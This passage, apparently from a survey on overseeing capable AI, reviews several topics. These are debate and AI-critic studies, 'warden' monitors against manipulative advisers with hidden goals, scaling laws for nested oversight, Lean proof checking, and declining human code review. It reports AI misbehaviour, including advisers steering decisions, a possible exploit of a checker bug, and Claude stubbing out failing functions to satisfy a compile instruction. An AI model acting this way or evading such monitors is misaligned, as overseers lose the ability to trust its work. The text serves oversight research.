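QuALITY passages are mostly fiction, and few judges care about the answers to questions on them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people hold firm views. Human judges assessed the claims after either a debate between two AI systems or a consultation with one. Their verdicts were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultation. On COVID-19, judges with mainstream beliefs gained up to 15.2 points. Sceptical judges who started out wrong also moved towards the accurate view, but by only 4.7 points. Irving and colleagues had worried about this kind of belief bias when they proposed debate.

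*Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. Participants were told that an AI system was correct most of the time but not always, as is true of most chatbots. The simple forms of assistance tested gave no overall advantage, although arguments for both answers did improve accuracy when the system was wrong. Overseers who check a claim by looking for support will often find some, even if the claim is false. In another study, participants researched the system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were false.

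Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work on assistance. Human judges in that work probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. A layperson who outperforms a 2022 chatbot by correcting its factual errors can add little once the chatbot stops making them. Recchia and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any form of oversight with deferring to the model. The physicians did worse than they would have by deferring, even while their AI was reliable.

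### AI critics and AI chaperones

Developers have used debate less often than a simpler arrangement in which one model points out flaws in another's work and a person decides what to do about them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticize summaries of texts. The criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. The researchers also found signs that models could recognize some flaws that they could not, or would not, describe. An overseer who receives no criticism therefore can't conclude that the critic found no flaws.

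*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes an AI critic that OpenAI trained to review computer code. People inserted bugs into programs and recorded them, so the critic's reports could be checked against known errors. On naturally occurring mistakes in a model's code, reviewers preferred the AI's critique to a human one in 63% of cases. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so they mainly helped by rejecting false alarms. A reviewer can often do this for code by running the program, but would have no similar way to dismiss a false alarm about an action they could not evaluate.

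In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested whether one AI could protect people while they talked to another. They recruited 120 people online and gave each four decisions to make, each with a separate AI adviser: which candidate to hire, which of three funds to invest in, which strategy to present to a board and how much access to give a coding agent. Two of each participant's four advisers had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. For half the participants, a "warden" model read the conversations and could privately warn the participant. It could not see the adviser's reasoning or block anything.

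Participants did what the manipulative adviser wanted in 65.4% of cases without the warden and 30.4% with it. The warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a weaker model than the adviser, Gemini 3 Flash. The reductions were 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board strategy. For hiring, the reduction was only 19 points and could have been due to chance.

The warden also warned people about honest advisers, and participants then followed good advice 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden tended to treat ordinary discussion of a candidate's strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the decision. Some of these warnings did no real harm. For example, participants who refused a justified request for access to a folder usually offered the agent the specific files it needed.

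The warden's usefulness depends on how common manipulation is, as with the anomaly detector that flagged 1% of harmless actions. In the experiment, half the advisers were manipulative. If instead 50 in 1,000 were, and the same percentages applied, the warden would prevent about 17 or 18 bad decisions, but about 82 people would turn down good advice. It would then be worth using only if the average successful manipulation did more than 4.7 times as much harm as the average rejection of good advice. If the two were equally harmful, manipulation would have to occur in about one conversation in five to justify using the warden. A coding agent that steals private files could easily do enough damage to justify the warnings, while a salesperson who recommends a slightly worse fund might not.

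Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which language models took the human role, across 14 kinds of decision. The manipulative adviser succeeded in 34.7% of them without a warden and 12.3% with one. Even wardens much less capable than the adviser reduced its success by 21.2 percentage points on average. This is encouraging for weaker overseers, but the task suited them. Participants could see the candidates' profiles or the funds' odds and fees, so anyone who looked carefully could find the better choice, and a warden mostly had to notice that the adviser was pushing the other way. When no one can tell which choice is better, a warden can still recognize pressure or flattery, but it has much less to compare the advice with.

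Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, but they had no way to check whether that trust was justified. They would presumably have trusted a warden with a hidden goal of its own about as much.

### How oversight changes with the capability gap

The experiments above each compare one or two levels of judge with one or two levels of debater. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to describe the whole relationship in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that is trying to get past it, and they rate both players with the Elo system from chess. In that system, a player whose rating is lower by D points wins with probability

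1/(1 + 10^(D/400)).

A player 400 points behind therefore wins about 9% of the time. A model's skill at overseeing or at evading oversight may not rise at the same rate as its general ability, so Engels and colleagues give each player a separate rating for each game. They assume this rating is flat while a model is too weak to play at all, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once the model plays about as well as the game allows. If the overseer's line is high or steep, the overseer can win even when it is the less capable model in general.

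They fitted these curves to language models playing four games: a debate, the party game Mafia, a game in which the overseer looks for a backdoor hidden in code, and a war game. They also considered *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Taking the best number of steps for a general gap of 400 Elo points, they estimated that the whole chain would succeed with these probabilities:

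| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further when the system at the top of the chain is stronger.

Nesting makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the overseer's job is easier than the evader's by the equivalent of 400 points. A single overseer then wins half the time against a system 400 points stronger. With one intermediate model 200 points stronger than the overseer, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With three intermediate models, each step succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. If evading is as easy as checking, adding even one intermediate model lowers the chance of success from 9% to about 6%.

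Debate has by far the highest figure, but even there the chain fails nearly half the time. The figures are also specific to these games and the models that played them. To use the method on real work, a developer would need to rate how well models evade oversight in that work, and that would require someone to know when an attempt to evade it had succeeded.

### Judging research that has no answer key

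AI companies hope to use AI systems for safety research, including research into overseeing AI. Some of this work is easy to score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy, and measured the results on public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and the agents did no better when they started from human ideas. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

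Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because they could use a benchmark to test whether a fix worked. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that can be assessed only by human judgement, because their errors get through when that judgement is flawed.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on judging which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a judgement that nobody can score objectively. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

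Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68%, counting only judgements in which a researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs for which one confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen preference on 77% of these.

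The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it on 60%. The other models' scores, which went as low as about 41%, were all compatible with guessing. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score within about 10 points of 50%. If all 19 models in the comparison guessed independently, there would be roughly a 40% chance that at least one would reach 60%. But Fable 5's score is probably not just luck, because it rose from 48% to 60% as the model spent more effort on reasoning, and by a similar amount when the model scored proposals one at a time. General ability did not guarantee a good score, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance although both were then among the best on general tests of AI agents.

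Some of the models' errors had little to do with research judgement. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although their instructions, like the researchers', told them not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. It scored 60% overall, so it must have got only about a quarter of the 18 pairs from the same question right, much worse than guessing. When the researchers hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. A developer might fix this bias fairly easily, but only because the human labels revealed it.

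The human labels have their own problems. Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to work out why the researchers had disagreed. In 17% of cases a researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% a researcher did not know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can clear up mistakes like these. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave or how well a technique would generalize, and another 21% came from different views of what makes research valuable. Discussing these differences may produce agreement without bringing anyone closer to the truth. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader doubted that either the researchers or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

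A score on TASTE therefore measures agreement with experienced researchers. A model with better judgement than theirs would lose points wherever it was right and they were wrong, and could score about the same as a model with somewhat worse judgement. The test can show that a model is a poor substitute for expert reviewers, but not that it has become a better judge than they are.

### Stand-ins for actions nobody can grade

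In nearly all these experiments, the researchers knew the answer in advance because they had the passage, the correct diagnosis or the location of the bug. They could therefore tell whether a method had worked, whereas an overseer most needs help with actions for which no answer is known. TASTE uses questions without known answers, but it treats one researcher's confident opinion as correct.

Similar experiments could use experts instead of laypeople. The experts could judge work in their own field that they cannot assess alone, as long as an experiment, a proof checker or the outcome of a forecast later provides the answer. Such tests would be more realistic than asking people about stories they have not read, but they would still leave out actions whose faults are never discovered. Training on human approval may favour those faults, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment with less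 capable judges.

The judges' ignorance was also often artificial. A person who has not read a story can understand any sentence of it that a debater quotes, so one good quotation may supply the information the judge was missing. Nobody knows how far success with such judges carries over to judges who lack a concept or a skill, and Kenton and colleagues' mixed results on mathematics and logic are a reason for caution.

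Failures in these experiments carry over more readily than successes to cases that people cannot evaluate. If physicians who can diagnose heart sounds side with a broken adviser in four cases out of ten, we have little reason to expect them to do better with advice they cannot assess at all. When assistance succeeds on questions with known answers, an overseer still needs some reason to think that the harder questions share the features that made the assistance work. For debate, this would mean showing that a dispute over a real action can come down to evidence that the judge can check, as the disputes over QuALITY did.

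## Case reports: AI results checked without full understanding

Mathematics provides one working example of how to oversee AI on questions that have no known answer. In 2026, AI systems solved many problems that had defeated mathematicians, who came to accept some of the results largely because a computer program had checked the proofs. In one case reported by Quanta Magazine, OpenAI announced on September 8 that a group of 10,000 AI agents had found a situation in which the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, "blow up". This settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians were confident in the result because it had been checked in the programming language Lean.

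### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians constantly build on earlier results that they have not checked themselves. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", because nobody has time to verify everything they use. A proof checker can do the checking for them by verifying every step of a formally written proof. Lean, introduced in 2013, is the most widely adopted proof checker.

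A Lean proof has to account for every step, including those an ordinary proof leaves for an expert to fill in. For example, when a proof concludes Q from "P implies Q" and P, Lean's *kernel*, the small program at its core, checks that the proof has established exactly those two statements. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the whole proof.

Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe Lean's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs, and think it suits mathematics done with AI. The check does not depend on where a proof came from, so the AI can search for a proof in ways that nobody understands, and a reader can accept the result without trusting the AI or following the argument.

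The kernel checks every step, so a single flaw cannot go unnoticed in a long proof as it can in an obfuscated argument. It can also check proofs far too long for anyone to read. According to Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years, in about 17 million lines of machine-checked code. At one line a second, a person would need about 4,700 hours to read the proof, more than two working years.

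A kernel can have faults too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept a proof of something false. An AI trained to get proofs accepted might learn to exploit such a bug. Users can guard against this by exporting a proof and checking it with other programs, as Lean's creator de Moura (2026) points out in *Lean*. A false proof would then have to get past all of them.

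### The statement still needs a reader

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement matches what they meant. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is to give a, b, c and n the type ℕ, the natural numbers. But in Lean ℕ includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false.

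That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would alert the author. A formal statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. For example, a version that accidentally covered only exponents divisible by 4 would have a valid proof, since Fermat settled that case in the seventeenth century. Lean would accept the proof, and anyone who did not read the statement closely might think it established the full theorem.

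Reading the statement can take a lot of work. The blog's author notes that one proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions just to state the conjecture. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in a library written by AI. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of those groups.

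The author considers Axiom's working proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. If the code had described one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. This reasoning is good but covers only one kind of mistake. If a definition were too broad and let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would still be true and might even be easier to prove.

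For reasons like this, some specialists in formal mathematics do not welcome its rapid growth. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, but warn that a badly executed one would probably do lasting damage. For example, a library could adopt a wrong definition that thousands of later theorems then rely on.

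### The release of 722 manuscripts

OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on October 6, 2026, and presented them as progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two borrowed from it.

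According to Xena, about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. The error therefore did not get past a formal check. OpenAI had also warned readers that results without a formal proof might contain mistakes, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*.

The withdrawals are weak evidence that formal checking made the other manuscripts more reliable. All three had the same error, and since 55% of the manuscripts had no code, an error occurring at random would more likely than not have been in one of those. A better reason to trust the checked proofs is that the kernel rejects any line that does not follow from the lines before it, and a sign error normally produces such a line. Three withdrawals in 722 also do not mean that only 0.4% of the manuscripts were wrong, because the withdrawals include only errors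 that someone found within a day.

A manuscript may also come with Lean code that does not prove its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and finds that in about 38 cases, or 13%, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper, an impressive result but weaker than the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered everything. The blog's author expects the remaining results to pass the necessary tests but notes that nobody has yet run them for many of these results.

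Running the check can be difficult too. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen the code compile, and it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anybody can in principle check a Lean proof, but reviewers of the largest ones may need to borrow hardware from the developer.

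Experts sometimes accept a result before checking it. In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved that the chance of winning many copies of certain quantum games at once falls as the number of copies grows, but he could not prove that it falls exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he describes receiving an OpenAI proof that he had not had time to read. "I presume the proof is correct," he wrote, because there was supposedly a Lean version. This is a sensible first guess, but it relies on somebody else having compared the statement in Lean with the theorem he cares about.

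### Reviewing the Yang–Mills proof

Five outside experts made that comparison for another OpenAI result, a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used the theory for decades, but nobody had shown that its quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. OpenAI presented a machine-checked proof of this in October 2026, which settles half of another Millennium Prize Problem. The other half, which concerns the smallest possible mass of a particle in the theory, was still open in late November.

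The proof is 1,147 pages long, according to Huxiu. The experts concentrated on what it proved. In a November 3 update, the committee of Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said it was checking that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal version agreed with the informal one. On November 25, in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the committee explained that this was the hard part because a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, but people have to judge "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

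The committee found that the formal statement OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. This is an easy mistake to make with an existence theorem, which lists properties and proves that at least one object has them all, because a simpler object may have them too. For example, a theory in which particles never interact satisfies many of the usual requirements for a quantum field theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

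Without that review, a valid proof of a weaker theorem would have passed for a proof of a stronger one. The construction turned out to be good enough for the stronger theorem, but the original computer check could not have shown this. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction is based, a fault that proof checkers are not designed to detect.

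The committee drew criticism for holding back OpenAI's material while it reviewed the proof. It still thinks a short, fixed delay before release is valuable, but it decided that the physics community should set any such policy. On November 25 it released the rest of the material, marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems.

### Solving a problem and understanding it

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. Their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can now solve major problems but argues that solving them is only a proxy for mathematicians' goal of understanding, and that the companies' push to solve them harms mathematics.

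The argument resembles Goodhart's law. Solving a famous problem usually required people to develop new ideas, which at least the solvers understood, so a solution was good evidence that understanding had increased. An AI can solve the problem without anyone gaining that understanding, so solutions are no longer a reliable measure of the understanding that was the goal.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) also objects that mathematicians did not ask for the work, and that OpenAI disregarded an advisory group's request that companies not test advanced problems on internal models.

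Losing understanding matters more for some uses of a result than for others. An engineer can rely on a checked proof that an algorithm always terminates without understanding the proof. A mathematician who wants to solve the next problem needs to know which idea made the proof work. An overseer is often closer to the mathematician, because someone who understands why a plan works can anticipate when it will stop working.

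On Mastodon, the mathematician theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a commentator who predicted that people will eventually read the proofs, fix them where necessary and write clearer versions, but that this will take time. The commentator found most or perhaps all of the papers hard to read, even for experts. Another reader had asked Claude to rewrite one of them and received a better version, so poor writing caused at least some of the difficulty.

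### Teaching grandmasters to play like AlphaZero

Chess provides more direct evidence that people can learn from unfamiliar machine behaviour. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, taught itself chess without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas that human players might not have. They compared the network's internal activity on lines of play it preferred with its activity on lines it rejected, and looked for patterns that separated the two. They kept the patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that another neural network could learn from examples.

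Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn these concepts. Each chose moves in a set of positions, studied similar positions with AlphaZero's play, and then chose moves in new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

The study was small. Each grandmaster saw only 12 to 16 positions at each stage, so the smallest gain was one extra position. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The researchers had also selected concepts that were easy to teach to another network, so they were probably easier for people to learn too. The results suggest that some unfamiliar strategies can be taught, but they give no estimate of how many.

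The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than verbal explanations, and they were scored on whether their moves matched AlphaZero's. A player can learn to find a move without being able to say exactly why it is good. Scoring by agreement is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero's wins establish its strength. An overseer who learned in the same way to predict a less trustworthy system's choices would find them more familiar but would have no better reason to approve of them.

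### A correct attack on encryption

A result can be correct, even well understood, and still be dangerous. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers with results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The Record reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that the proofs are machine-checked in Lean. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems.

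The attack is an algorithm for a quantum computer that solves certain lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial time*, which means that the number of steps may grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but much more slowly than an exponential. Such an algorithm can still be too slow to be a practical threat. For example, an imaginary algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps on a problem of size n would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for n = 1,024. That is far fewer than the 2¹⁰²⁴ steps of a simple exponential method, but a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years.

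Whether the attack endangers anyone therefore depends on facts the theorem leaves out, including which lattice problems real systems rely on and how large they are. A panel of cryptographers considered such questions in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main US lattice-based standards, but expected the attack to improve. It advised organizations to keep moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. On December 3, NIST, the US agency that sets the standards, said it remained confident in them.

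Lean checked the proofs and the panel assessed how the attack might develop, so either could be wrong without the other. The panel's forecast that the attack will improve could be wrong even if every theorem in the papers is true. If the panel had overlooked a way to extend the attack to the US standards, checking the proofs again would not have revealed it.

Formal checking can also make a harmful result more harmful. An attack that doesn't work threatens nobody, but a hostile reader who sees a proof that an attack works knows it is worth developing. Lean applied the same standard to the three papers that help defenders and the one that could help attackers, so an overseer who approved every result that passed would have approved all four.

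### Software that provably avoids some faults

Proof checkers can help prevent harm more directly when people can state in advance exactly what must not happen. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, it first fixed bugs it had found. Such work used to be extremely slow, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

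One of the new proofs is about a library for RISC-V, a widely used chip design. It establishes that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Ordinary testing can only try some of those inputs. But each part of the property also limits what the proof covers:

| Part of the property | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Single-threaded | Faults that arise when several parts of a program run at once |
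| Test programs built from the library | Programs that use the library in other ways |
| No crash from a memory error | Wrong answers, or secrets disclosed without a crash |
| Inputs up to a set size | Larger inputs |

Suppose a login program accepts one secret master password for every account. A proof that the program has no memory errors could be valid even though the program is badly insecure. Somebody has to think of the missing requirement and add it to the statement being proved.

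Stronger properties have similar gaps. De Moura describes how a general-purpose AI translated the file-compression library zlib into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. What "correct" means depends on the property chosen. An obvious choice is that compressing a file and then decompressing it must return the original. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy this, so users would also want to know that the compressed files are smaller or follow the standard format.

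A memory error can be defined precisely, but nobody can write a formal definition for much of what people want from AI, such as a fair hiring decision or a safe plan for a company. An AI could prove facts about a mathematical model of the plan, and people would then have to judge whether the model leaves out anything important. That may be easier than judging the plan directly, but only if the model is simple enough for them to understand and close enough to the real world.

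### How these cases reach the public

Case reports can show that something is possible. For example, one machine-checked proof is enough to show that people can reasonably accept a result they have not followed. But case reports are much less useful for estimating how often AI work succeeds or is wrong without anyone noticing, because companies usually choose which results to publish.

The October release is one of the few for which the approximate number of attempted problems is known. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), and the release contained 372 of them, or about 9%. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, which covers an earlier set of ten results, Mowshowitz quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but Brown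 did not say how many.

The cases are also selected by subject. Many come from mathematics and software because people can state many problems in these fields exactly and a program can check the answers. Theoretical physics, by comparison, often lacks such a program. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test organized by the physicist Suvrat Raju. Physicists contributed problems they had solved but never published, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. When the set was complete, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90% of them.

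Huxiu reports that the model's final score was 49 out of 50 and that it found subtle errors in several of the experts' own answers. An organizer who assumed the experts were right would have marked some of the model's correct answers wrong. The calculations were well defined, so physicists could recheck their work and find their mistakes once the model's answers differed from theirs. They were able to evaluate the answers even though they had failed to produce correct ones themselves.

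Huxiu also mentions researchers who say they have used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new approach to quantum gravity, the long-sought theory that would reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics. No experiment can currently test the proposal, and no proof checker can determine whether it describes the real world. If it is wrong, it may never be withdrawn.

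## Observations of human review in deployed systems

Most organizations that use AI agents have no proof checker for the agents' work and rely on people to review it. A reviewer may miss a mistake because they don't have enough time to check the work, or because they couldn't understand it however long they had. The actions are beyond evaluation only in the second case, but a missed mistake does as much damage in either.

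An organization that is short of review time can hire more reviewers, slow down production or check a sample. These measures don't help much if no reviewer understands the work. People who stop reading the work for lack of time may also gradually stop understanding it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They also know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses scalable oversight methods in production.

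Most of the available observations come from software development, where companies keep a record of every change and every review.

### A company that doubled its output

Developers usually submit a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before the change is merged into the product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

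The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. Review changed as follows:

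| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests without human review rose more than these percentages did, because total volume also grew. Before the change, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. Afterwards, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before, and 32% of them, or about 99, had no human review. That is nine times as many.

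This looks mainly like a shortage of time. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. However, the records do not show whether reviewers who approved a change without comment had understood it, had not read it, or had read it without understanding it. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. He and colleagues attribute this to a bottleneck in human review, but code that is harder to understand could cause a similar delay.

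### Why a steady revert rate proves little

Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused a problem, so one might expect more reverts if reviewers were letting more faulty code through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature over the next week or two.

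This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues conclude from it. It does not show that review was working. Before a fault leads to a revert, somebody has to notice it, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of repairing it. The revert rate therefore depends on the quality of the code, the quality of the review and how closely people watch the product afterwards. Very different situations can produce the same rate, as in these invented figures for 1,000 submitted changes:

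| | Faulty changes submitted | Stopped by reviewers | Merged | Noticed later and reverted | Never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Better code, weaker review | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Same code, weaker review, less attention afterwards | 100 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

A manager who saw only the ten reverts could not tell these cases apart, although the last one leaves three times as many faults in the product. A steady revert rate can also hide growth in the total, since reverts triple when the number of changes triples. He and colleagues add that reverts miss slow damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

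Reverts are especially uninformative about actions that people cannot evaluate. A developer who could not see what was wrong with a change during review may still not see it a month later, unless the change causes a visible failure.

### Review in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in reviewers' attention to public code. They compared pull requests from early 2024 with those from late 2025 to mid-2026 in more than 2,000 open-source repositories run by AI developers and other large organizations. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line as in early 2024 on changes with detectable AI use, and 46% as many on other changes.

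Over the same period, the typical regular contributor began submitting 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying 2.8 by 0.46 gives about 1.3, so reviewers may have written slightly more comments in total, spread over far more code. That again suggests a shortage of time, although the two figures come from different groups of contributors and the calculation is rough.

The share of pull requests with a formal human review was more stable. It stayed near 80% for changes with no sign of AI use. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted each contributor equally. People formally reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes from 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter, down from about half in early 2024.

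*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, examined changes that people made with AI. Changes from developers with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, even though they might seem to need the closest review. Most of all the AI-assisted changes were closed without any explicit review.

Human review can still stop serious harm when someone does it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has reported that during a test in July 2026, an AI agent made a harmful contribution to an open-source project and a human reviewer stopped it. A competent reader could recognize the harm, so the reviewer needed time and attention but no help understanding what the agent had done. The incident is a good reason to keep people in the process, but we can't use it to estimate how often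 they succeed, because harmful contributions that reviewers approve may never be reported.

### Accepting a million lines on the strength of tests

Some code changes are now too large for any reviewer to read in a reasonable time. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript software. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, and the translation took 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

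The final change added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read it, roughly a working year. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes what he relied on instead:

| Check | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Rust's compiler | Errors in the form of the code and many mistakes in handling memory |
| Bun's existing test suite | About 60,000 tests, with more than a million individual checks on some systems |
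| AI reviewers | Every line, read by two copies of Claude that had not written it |
| Sumner himself | The translation guide, the work of the AI reviewers and a lot of the code, side by side with the original |

The AI reviewers saw only the changed code and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case, they found that the new code released memory that another component was still using. The code had compiled and looked plausible.

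Sumner also supervised how Claude produced the code. When he asked for every part of the program to compile, Claude replaced some functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which satisfied the instruction without doing the job. It also began to add long comments justifying its workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within hours. He could recognize and correct a bad pattern without having read a million lines of code.

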